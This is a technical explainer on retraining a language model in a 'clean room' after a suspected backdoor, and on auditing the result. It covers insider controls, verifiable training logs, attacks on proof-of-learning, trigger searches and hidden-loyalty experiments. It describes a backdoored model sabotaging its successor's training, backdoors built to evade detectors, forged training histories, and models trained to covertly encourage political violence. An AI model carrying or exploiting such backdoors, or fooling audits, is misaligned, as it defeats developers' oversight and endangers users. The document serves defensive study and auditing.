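Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. Junior engineers have more direct access to data and weights and attract less attention. The same rules should therefore apply to everyone. An executive who does not work on the training needs no account in the clean room, and seniority should not exempt anyone from needing a second approval.

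The log keeper also needs protection from pressure. They could report to the board or an outside auditor, so the head of training can't dismiss them for raising an alarm. Emergencies sometimes require a quick override, but overrides should still take two people and automatically notify someone outside the company.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge by giving each filtering stage to a different team, so that no single insider knows how to get poisoned data past every stage. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity, which could make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who know the filtering pipeline.

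All these controls slow the work. Banerjee and Aarne say that many such measures carry "significant productivity taxes" and that this friction keeps the industry from adopting them. Leaving a thousand rented chips idle for a day while a training engineer waits for a signature costs $60,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour. The team can avoid much of this delay by finishing most approvals before it rents the chips, keeping an approver on call during the run, and agreeing in advance on routine actions, such as restarting a crashed job with unchanged code and data. The controls are also easier to accept in a clean room than in everyday research, because they last for one project and the team should change very little once training starts.

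### Keeping the suspect model out

The developer may already use the suspect model in its everyday work, so excluding it takes deliberate effort. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports that AI generates 25 to 30% of new code at major technology companies, but individual programmers may rely on it far more. For one such programmer, they cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his own code contributions in December 2025. If a developer's staff relied on AI this heavily and the developer came to suspect its main coding model, that model could have written much of its recent training code.

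In Thompson's attack, the compiler put the backdoor into its successor because programmers used it to build that successor. Similarly, a backdoored model that helps build its replacement could alter the training code, falsify labels, let poisoned documents through a filter, or approve the behaviour that the tests should catch.

None of this requires detailed planning by the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, would have many opportunities to tamper with the training of its successor. None of the evidence described here shows a backdoored model doing this in a real training run, so the exclusion is a precaution, but it takes little effort compared with retraining again.

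The exclusion has to cover less obvious uses of the model, such as code editors that suggest lines as people type, automated reviewers that comment on changes, and agents that can merge code themselves. The team should remove these tools from the clean room and from any computer that staff use to prepare code or data for it. The team should also exclude closely related models, because they may share the backdoor.

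The simplest way to deal with code the suspect model has already written is to return to the version from the last trusted point and add back only the changes the retraining needs. People should rewrite or closely review those changes. If the model was already writing code before that point, the team has to review the older code too, starting with the scripts that load, filter and label data.

The team can still use AI. An unrelated model from another developer could draft code or look for errors outside the clean room, and its output would need the same two-person approval as anything else brought in. That model could have its own backdoor, so it is best suited to tasks where a person can check the result, such as writing a 50-line script. Nobody can check a million filtering decisions by hand. For filtering, simple published rules or a small classifier trained on verified data are easier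 to inspect, even if they make more mistakes.

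## Running the training and proving what was run

Once the clean room is built and contains the data, the team has to train the model and leave a record that outsiders can check. Nobody can tell from a model's finished weights what data it was trained on, so without such a record, outsiders have to trust the developer's claim that it retrained on clean data.

### The signed plan

Before training starts, the team writes down everything that determines the result. Two people sign the document, and an outside auditor receives its hash, so nobody can swap a dataset halfway through and claim that was always the plan.

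| Part of the plan | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | The manifest version and its Merkle root |
| Order | The mixing rule and the random seed that together decide which documents go into which step |
| Code | The commit identifier and the hash of the container image |
| Settings | Model size, batch size, learning rate at each stage, number format |
| Starting point | The seed for fresh random weights, or the hash of a trusted checkpoint |
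| Machines | GPU type and number, driver and library versions |
| Exceptions | What the program may skip or restart, and when |

Exceptions, such as rules for skipping updates, are easy to leave out of a training plan. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. The training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient became unusually large. This happened twice, removing 10 of 80,957 steps. If the plan didn't include this rule, an auditor who found the ten missing updates would have reason to suspect tampering.

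Long training runs rarely go exactly to plan. If the team has to lower the learning rate in the third week, it should record the change in a signed and dated amendment and leave the original plan unchanged.

### The pilot run

A pilot run trains a smaller model, or trains for a shorter time, with the same code and container image as the full run. It takes little enough compute that the team can run it twice on identical machines and compare the hashes of the weights after every step. A mismatch means that something outside the plan is affecting the result. The team can also stop a pilot halfway, restart it from a checkpoint and see whether it ends with the same weights. A pilot should expose simple mistakes too, such as a loader that reads one source twice.

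Some faults appear only well into a run. In an early version of Gensyn's 400-billion-token run, a bug in the attention code made the gradients grow slowly, starting at about 116 billion tokens. A pilot that covered only the first tenth of the run would have missed it.

A short pilot is a poor test for backdoors. If 250 poisoned documents got past the data checks, a pilot trained on a random 1% of the data would include only two or three of them. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor.

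Training a small model on all the data is a better test. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 5% of the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same tokens. But the smallest models in the 250-document experiment trained on at most about 24 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether their backdoors would have survived training on ten times as much text.

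A small model may also be unable to perform the planted behaviour. If it can barely write a working function, it can't write one with a subtle flaw on command. Larger models may learn malicious behaviour faster. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models picked it up after less exposure to a small amount of poisoned data. A clean pilot is a reason to start the full run, but the team should repeat the pilot's tests on the full-size model's checkpoints as they appear.

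### The full run and its checkpoints

During the full run, the program hashes the training state after every step and sends the hash to the log server. With SHA-256, the hashes for 100,000 steps fill only 3.2 megabytes.

An auditor who wants to repeat part of the run must start from a full checkpoint, not just the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Leaving any of these out can change later training steps.

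Full checkpoints are large. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. A common arrangement stores each average in 4 bytes, a precise copy of the weight in 4 more, and a shorter copy for most calculations in 2, which makes 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one checkpoint takes

70 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes = 0.98 × 10¹² bytes, or 0.98 terabytes

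Over a run of 100,000 steps, the total depends on how often the program saves one:

| Save a checkpoint | Number saved | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100,000 | 98 petabytes (98,000 terabytes) |
| Every 100 steps | 1,000 | 980 terabytes |
| Every 1,000 steps | 100 | 98 terabytes |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, saving every step would cost about $2 million a month, and saving every thousandth step would cost about $2,000. Saving less often makes each check longer, because an auditor may have to repeat up to 1,000 steps to reach the one in question, though that is only 1% of the run.

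Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Its model has 1.61 billion parameters and stores no second copy of the weights, so its state needs about 10 bytes per parameter. Roughly 810 full checkpoints would therefore fill about 13 terabytes.

Steps repeated after a restart double as an integrity check. Engineering problems split Gensyn's run into seven segments. After each interruption, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. A clean-room team can do the same after every crash and stop if the hashes differ.

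When training ends, two people sign a statement that contains the hash of the plan, the Merkle root of all the step hashes, and the hash of the final weights. The signatures show only who vouches for the statement. To test it, an outsider has to repeat some of the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

### Why identical runs diverge

Two runs with the same data, code and seed often end with different weights. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

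A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. Memory delays can also change the order of operations, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Donaghy and colleagues describe other reasons why rerunning the same training can give different results. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on different makes of processor, and ordinary data loaders change the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes.

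Each difference is tiny, but every step builds on the weights from the step before. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They trained it twice for 200 epochs, with the same starting weights and the same batches. The two sets of final weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two models with unrelated starting weights and batches. A "deterministic" setting in PyTorch, a common training library, reduced this to 57% but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help with the larger ResNet-50. When they repeated only one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1%.

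### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Because the differences stay small over short stretches of training, an auditor can check a run in pieces. Jia and colleagues based their proof-of-learning protocol on this.

1. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
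3. The verifier tests whether the first weights look like random starting weights. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. For each epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the *Q* largest moves.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint *W*ₜ at the start of each chosen stretch, repeats the *k* steps to get *W*′, and accepts the stretch if

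*d*(*W*′, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where *d* is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for hardware noise.

The verifier repeats *Q* × *k* steps per epoch, where *Q* is the number of stretches it checks and *k* is the number of steps between checkpoints. If the trainer saves only one checkpoint per epoch, checking one stretch in each epoch means repeating the whole run, so the trainer must save more checkpoints to reduce the verifier's computation.

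Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that it could take much less. They made small changes to training examples so that invented checkpoints appeared to follow from one another within the tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include some of the protocol's original designers, re-examined the earlier attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They couldn't get one to work, and found that the other depended on the attacker setting the checkpoint interval, which the verifier should set. They also found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. Some weaknesses come from the tolerance. Another comes from the rule for choosing which stretches to check, because an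 attacker who knows that the verifier checks the largest moves in the weights can steer it towards stretches that will pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed scaling the method and making it resistant to attack as unsolved problems.

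These attacks mainly involved a thief who has the final weights and wants to fake a training history to claim ownership. After a retraining, the concern is that an insider trained on hidden data but reported using clean data. The tolerance is a problem here too. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a training log can name different examples from those used while the updates stay almost identical.

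### Checking the declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses hidden data more directly. Its protocol uses the fact that a language model fits a piece of text unusually well just after training on it.

1. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes with a number of the trainer's choice, and hashes the result to get the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one example would change both completely.
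2. The trainer saves checkpoints and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and data order match it.
4. For about 1% of the examples in each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier computes a memorisation score, *M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on example *d*). The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*.
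5. The verifier retrains any segment that looks suspicious.

If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on one training document is 2.9, the document's score is the difference, 0.3. If its score was 0.0 at the previous checkpoint, the model probably trained on it between the two checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested published Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The checks detected transcripts that joined two different runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped part of their declared data. The checks required 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retrained segments.

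Extra data is harder to detect because the verifier can't compute a score for documents the developer has not declared. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared code to one segment, the weights moved further than usual, and retraining that segment exposed the addition. The poison in the 250-document experiment was a far smaller addition, and Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot spot inserted backdoors. The method provides useful evidence that the developer trained on the declared data, but it can't rule out additional data.

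### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making two different GPUs produce exactly the same weights.

1. The trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit precision, then rounds it to 32 bits.
2. When a value lies close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers, the trainer records whether it went up or down.
3. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes.
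4. The auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU and follows the recorded direction wherever the two machines would have rounded differently.
5. The auditor compares the two Merkle roots. If they differ, a search down the tree finds the first checkpoint where the runs disagree.

Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999, the auditor's computes 2.5001, and both round to a whole number. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. If the trainer logs that it rounded down, the auditor can round down too, so both start the next calculation from 2.

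The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters). It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, which would be 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. The auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which entries the auditor will need.

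A dishonest trainer could record false rounding directions, but that would only let them choose among slightly different models that all come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues therefore argue that the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way. The larger drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the whole run. Any large model also has to be trained across many machines, which the researchers leave for future work.

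Cryptographic proofs would spare the auditor from repeating any of the training, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step.

### Exact replay in 2026

Gensyn's approach needs no rounding log because its software adds numbers in one fixed order on every type of chip and always rounds multiplication and addition separately. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, and the order of the data does not depend on the number of GPUs. Training used 48 GPUs for about 28 days, but Donaghy and colleagues say anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary GPU or processor and get exactly the same bits. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run.

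This is the most complete public example of a checkable training run, though the account comes from the company that built it, and the model, at 1.61 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Volunteers picking steps at random would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957 steps, so somebody would have to assign the steps.

Xia and colleagues tested exact replay on larger models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning and only when the auditor used the same type of GPU as the trainer. Their auditor picks steps at random after the trainer has handed over hashes of the whole record, so the trainer cannot correct only the steps that will be checked.

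In one test they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. They falsified the reported loss at step 19 and the reported size of the weight change at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected step 35. Separate checks caught the other two. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, even though it stopped at the first rejection. The auditor has to replay the steps before a chosen step to reach it, so checking a tenth of the steps can take much more than a tenth of the training time.

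Exact replay also slows the original training. The 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer to train, depending on the length of the text, almost entirely because deterministic arithmetic is slower.

### How much to recompute

Suppose the 100,000-step run has 100 segments of 1,000 steps, each starting from a saved state. An auditor recomputes *s* of the *N* segments at random, and *m* of them are false. The chance of catching at least one is

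1 − C(*N* − *m*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| False segments | Recompute 5 of 100 | Recompute 20 of 100 | Recompute 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% | 97% |
| 20 | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If only one segment is false, the auditor's chance of catching it equals the share of the run that they repeat. Random checks are therefore good at exposing widespread cheating but can easily miss a single change.

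The chance of catching a backdoor by recomputing a few training segments depends on how the poisoned documents are distributed. If an insider scattered 250 undeclared documents randomly across a run's 100 segments, about 92 segments would contain at least one, and an exact replay of two segments would almost certainly expose the fraud. If the insider put all 250 in one segment, recomputing five segments would catch it only 5% of the time. A segment of a thousand steps still has room for many separate updates on the poisoned documents, so concentrating them might not stop the backdoor from working.

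Auditors could look first at steps with unusual loss or unusually large weight changes. When Xia and colleagues assigned most checks to such steps, audits designed to catch a falsified learning rate took 49% or 67% less time than purely random audits. Audits designed to catch skipped updates took 38% longer, because the steps with skipped updates did not look unusual. The researchers used their knowledge of which steps were false to decide how many checks each audit needed. They did not test whether steps with undeclared poisoned documents would stand out, so random selection is the safer default.

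Recomputing every segment roughly doubles the cost of training, but it may be worth the money after a suspected compromise. The auditor already has every segment's starting checkpoint, so many groups of machines can replay different segments at the same time.

### Voting to limit leftover poison

Even a complete replay shows only that the declared data and code produced the weights. If the declared data is poisoned, the replay reproduces the backdoor and the audit passes. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their audit.

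Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, limits the effect of undiscovered poison on a classifier. Like SISA, it trains a separate model on each part of the data and lets the models vote. A fixed rule, such as a hash of the example's content, assigns each example to a part.

Adding one bad example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning category has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂, the result cannot change unless the attacker adds more than

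*r* = ⌊(*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 1) / 2⌋

bad examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, suppose 11 models judge whether a document is safe, and the vote is 8 to 3. Then *r* = 2. Two bad examples could at worst make it 6 to 5, which leaves the result unchanged, but three could make it 5 to 6. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part.

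This guarantee holds even if nobody knows the trigger or finds the poison. It means only that this number of bad examples could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

For large language models, guaranteeing a result against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, because the winning output needs a lead of at least 501 votes. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each, enough for a model of only about 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can completely control the model trained on it. The 250-document experiment suggests this is far too pessimistic, but no proof supports using fewer models.

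Free-form answers are as hard to combine here as with SISA. The models could vote on one token at a time, but a single changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it. The developer also can't save money by starting all the models from one pretrained model, because a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

The method suits the small classifiers that help prepare the data better. A team with 100,000 labelled documents could train 101 classifiers on about 1,000 documents each, then keep or reject each new document by majority vote. If the vote were 90 to 11, an attacker would have to add at least 40 bad examples to the labelled set to reverse it.

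## Testing the retrained model and returning it to service

A replay can't reveal poison in the declared data, so testing the finished model is the developer's last chance to catch a backdoor before release. People outside the training team should write down the pass marks and then run the tests, because a developer who has just paid for a second training run will want the model to pass.

No published guidance appears to set out acceptance tests for this situation. The following order is an inference and starts with the tests that give the clearest results.

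| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known triggers and variants | The backdoor that prompted the retraining rarely or never responds to these inputs | Any other trigger |
| 2. Old and new models on the same inputs | The new model lacks the odd behaviour the old one showed on them | Poison that both models learned from |
| 3. Search for unknown triggers | The search found no trigger of the kinds it can find | Long phrases, topics and situations |
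| 4. Internal activations | Nothing resembles the backdoors used to build the detector | A backdoor that works differently |
| 5. Capability and safety | The model can do its job and refuses what it should | Almost any backdoor |

### Known triggers and the 3/*n* bound

If investigators recovered the trigger, the testers add it to many ordinary prompts and look for the planted behaviour. They also try fragments of the trigger, because part of one sometimes works alone, as well as misspellings, translations and other positions in the prompt. They then run each prompt without the trigger, and again with a harmless string of similar length in its place. Even a clean coding model sometimes writes insecure code, so the testers need to know whether the trigger makes it do so more often.

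Suppose the behaviour never appears. The 3/*n* rule for samples of documents then applies to trials too. If *p* is the chance that it appears on one input, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the model does not misbehave in 3,000 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate of misbehavior is below about 0.1%. It could still misbehave up to about 1,000 times if it receives a million inputs like those tested.

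The bound covers only the kind of input the testers sampled. If the 3,000 trials consisted of 50 variants with 60 prompts each, the 0.1% bound applies to the mixture, while the bound for each variant is 5% because it had only 60 trials. Running a single prompt 3,000 times gives a bound for that prompt alone.

For the same reason, the bound does not cover a trigger that nobody tried. If a backdoor always responds to a phrase found in one of every ten million ordinary requests, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, so the test will almost certainly miss the backdoor. The 0.1% bound is still correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker who knows the phrase can activate the backdoor every time.

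### Comparing the old and new models

The testers next run both models on the same inputs, keeping the suspect model on an isolated machine. They start with the conversations in which users reported strange behaviour, then use a broad sample of past requests.

Two separately trained models word their answers differently, so comparing the text directly produces too many differences to read. One alternative is to measure how surprising each of the old model's answers is to the new model. For an answer *a* of *N* tokens to a prompt *q*,

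gap = (1/*N*) · [log *p*(*a* | *q*, old model) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, new model)]

If the old model gave each token a probability of 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.1, the gap in log probability is ln 8, or about 2.1, per token. People then read the answers with the largest gaps. Many will differ for ordinary reasons, such as newer data, but some might contain a trigger that the investigation missed. This method is a suggestion that nobody appears to have tested after a real compromise.

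A small gap is weaker evidence, because two models that learned from the same poisoned documents may give the same bad answer. It helps to run the inputs through an unrelated developer's model as well.

### Searching for unknown triggers

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible single-token triggers. Trying each one on 30 prompts requires three million short answers, which is feasible. There are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers therefore need methods that narrow the search, such as Microsoft's trigger scanner.

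Hughes, Xing and colleagues backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested several methods on them. They scanned a list of likely triggers plus 12,000 random tokens for strings that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

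They also tried an optimisation method that builds a string step by step to produce the bad behaviour. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues argue that this kind of defence is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something much like a backdoor, so a search for any unusual response would turn up many harmless examples. After a compromise, the developer usually knows one bad behaviour to look for, but a second backdoor could cause a different one.

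The clean-room team also has the training data, which Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender would lack. Finding a candidate string next to the bad behaviour in that data is much stronger evidence of poisoning than the model's response alone.

### Internal activations and ordinary tests

When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody knows whether the probes work on models trained to hide their backdoors better.

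A probe built on the suspect model won't work on a replacement trained from different random weights, because the two models arrange their activations differently. The testers have to build a new probe, for example by using copies of the new model with planted backdoors. It will recognise backdoors like the planted ones but may miss others. Hughes and colleagues also measured the internal direction associated with refusal, but it differed too little between clean and backdoored models to be used as a detector.

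The capability and safety tests come last. They should cover any language or subject that lost data during verification, and the safety tests have to be as thorough as those for any new model.

### Positive controls

A clean result means little unless the testers would have found a backdoor if there had been one. This can be checked with a positive control, in which someone outside the test team plants a harmless backdoor in a separate copy of the model, such as one that makes it mention herons whenever the user names a certain town. The testers receive this copy and several clean ones in random order, and examine them all with the methods and time they will spend on the real model. If they miss the planted backdoor, a clean report on the real model is weak evidence, and if they flag the clean copies, their alarms are unreliable too.

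Finding one planted backdoor isn't enough to show that the testers can find them reliably. Even if they find ten out of ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and that bound applies only to the kinds of backdoor planted. The planted backdoors should therefore include some that are hard to find, such as one triggered by a topic or one that only slightly biases the model's output.

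Planting a backdoor by quick fine-tuning can make the exercise too easy. In the models made by Hughes and colleagues, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than in models fine-tuned on clean data. An attacker who poisoned the pretraining data might leave no such side effect. Poisoning a small pilot model during pretraining would give a more realistic control. The team should store every control copy separately and block its hash in the model registry, so that nobody releases it by mistake.

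Anthropic researchers used a similar exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools that split the model's internal activity into separate features could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. The follow-up, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, uses AI agents as auditors because people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and because expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill.

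Anthropic has since released 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, which testers could use for practice. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI auditor made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour of each of these models and succeeded if any guess was correct. Even so, it succeeded only 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read the models' internals did worse than the best tools that only exchanged text with them, so the success of internal tools in the earlier exercise may not generalise.

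### BadBone

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor in an image classifier that the attacker supplies. The victim adapts the classifier to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of coloured pixels to add around every picture. The backdoor works only when the picture has both a learned border and the trigger, a small white square.

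To plant the backdoor, the attacker alternates between learning a border, as the victim will later, and fine-tuning the model to mislabel pictures that have both the border and the square. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, one poisoned model labelled 98.66% of triggered pictures as automobiles, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without the border, the square had no measurable effect.

The team tried three detection methods and one removal method, NAD, on six poisoned models. It tried two other removal methods on a single model.

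| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Passed all six, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 (2 raises an alarm) |
| ABS | Detection | Passed all six |
| MNTD | Detection | Caught the two BiT models; at most 40% of its 50 classifiers flagged any of the other four |
| NAD | Removal | The attack described above still succeeded 99.10% of the time |
| CLP | Removal | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
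| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says detection methods miss the backdoor because users scan the model before adapting it, while the backdoor is inactive. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues say they ran the detection methods on the adapted models. Scanning a model after adapting it may therefore not be enough to find a backdoor.

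It is still sensible to test every form of the new model that the developer will release, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, and to try the known triggers in each. BadBone is a narrow threat because the attacker has to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the attack may work poorly if the victim doesn't match the old labels to the new ones as the supplier recommends. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Help Net Security says there is no record of the attack in deployed systems.

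### Models with a hidden loyalty

A secretly loyal model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence and other extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The 60,237 training conversations included near misses in which the model refused, such as the same situation with a different politician. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

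The auditors could only exchange text with the models. They used five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, and collected 30 responses per technique at each of five levels of prior knowledge. They detected nothing when they knew only that a hidden objective or a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty but not the politician. Once they knew the politician, they succeeded in up to 17% of responses, depending on the model and technique.

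Zero detections in 30 responses puts an upper bound of about 10% on the detection rate, so these audits could have missed a weak signal. The loyalty was also narrow. Even when Petri, an automated auditor, was given the politician's identity and the circumstances, the three models showed the behaviour in only 40 to 50% of its conversations.

In the same Petri test, the clean 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so without that comparison an auditor could have wrongly judged a clean model to be compromised. Changing the politician's name was more informative. In a separate test of the 7-billion-parameter model with the five techniques, the loyalty appeared in 18% of responses for the real principal and 4 to 8% for four other politicians.

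*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests testing a list of plausible principals, such as governments, companies and powerful individuals. Even a short list of 50 principals, tested in 40 kinds of situation with 20 conversations for each combination, requires 40,000 conversations.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, and a sample of the same size would almost never include any of 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

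### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might improve the tests above, but there are provably some backdoors that no practical test can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company can later get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

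Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a check to the model that treats some of those digits as a signature on the rest of the application. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Only the company has the private key, so the bank can't produce a valid signature or find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee applies only if the tester is limited to querying the model, since someone who reads the weights might notice the check.

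The second construction resists detection by a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer of random weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws random weights that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer.

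Both results assume that the tester has limited computing power and that the cryptographic problems are hard. The second also applies to a setting far from modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this result requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one version gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

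Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks and show that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from clean ones. Their proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights and a limit on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes hard-to-detect backdoors in more modern image models. A construction by other researchers covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

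Three replies look for a defence that doesn't involve inspecting the model for a backdoor.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the defender picks a random number, say 10, and uses the program to compute 3 + 10 and 4 − 10, then to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives 7 almost every time. The method works only when the correct answers follow a known mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear function. No comparable method is known for writing code or answering questions.

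The second defence checks each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is possible for some simple classes of function, including any that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but only if the trigger is chosen at random rather than by the attacker. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

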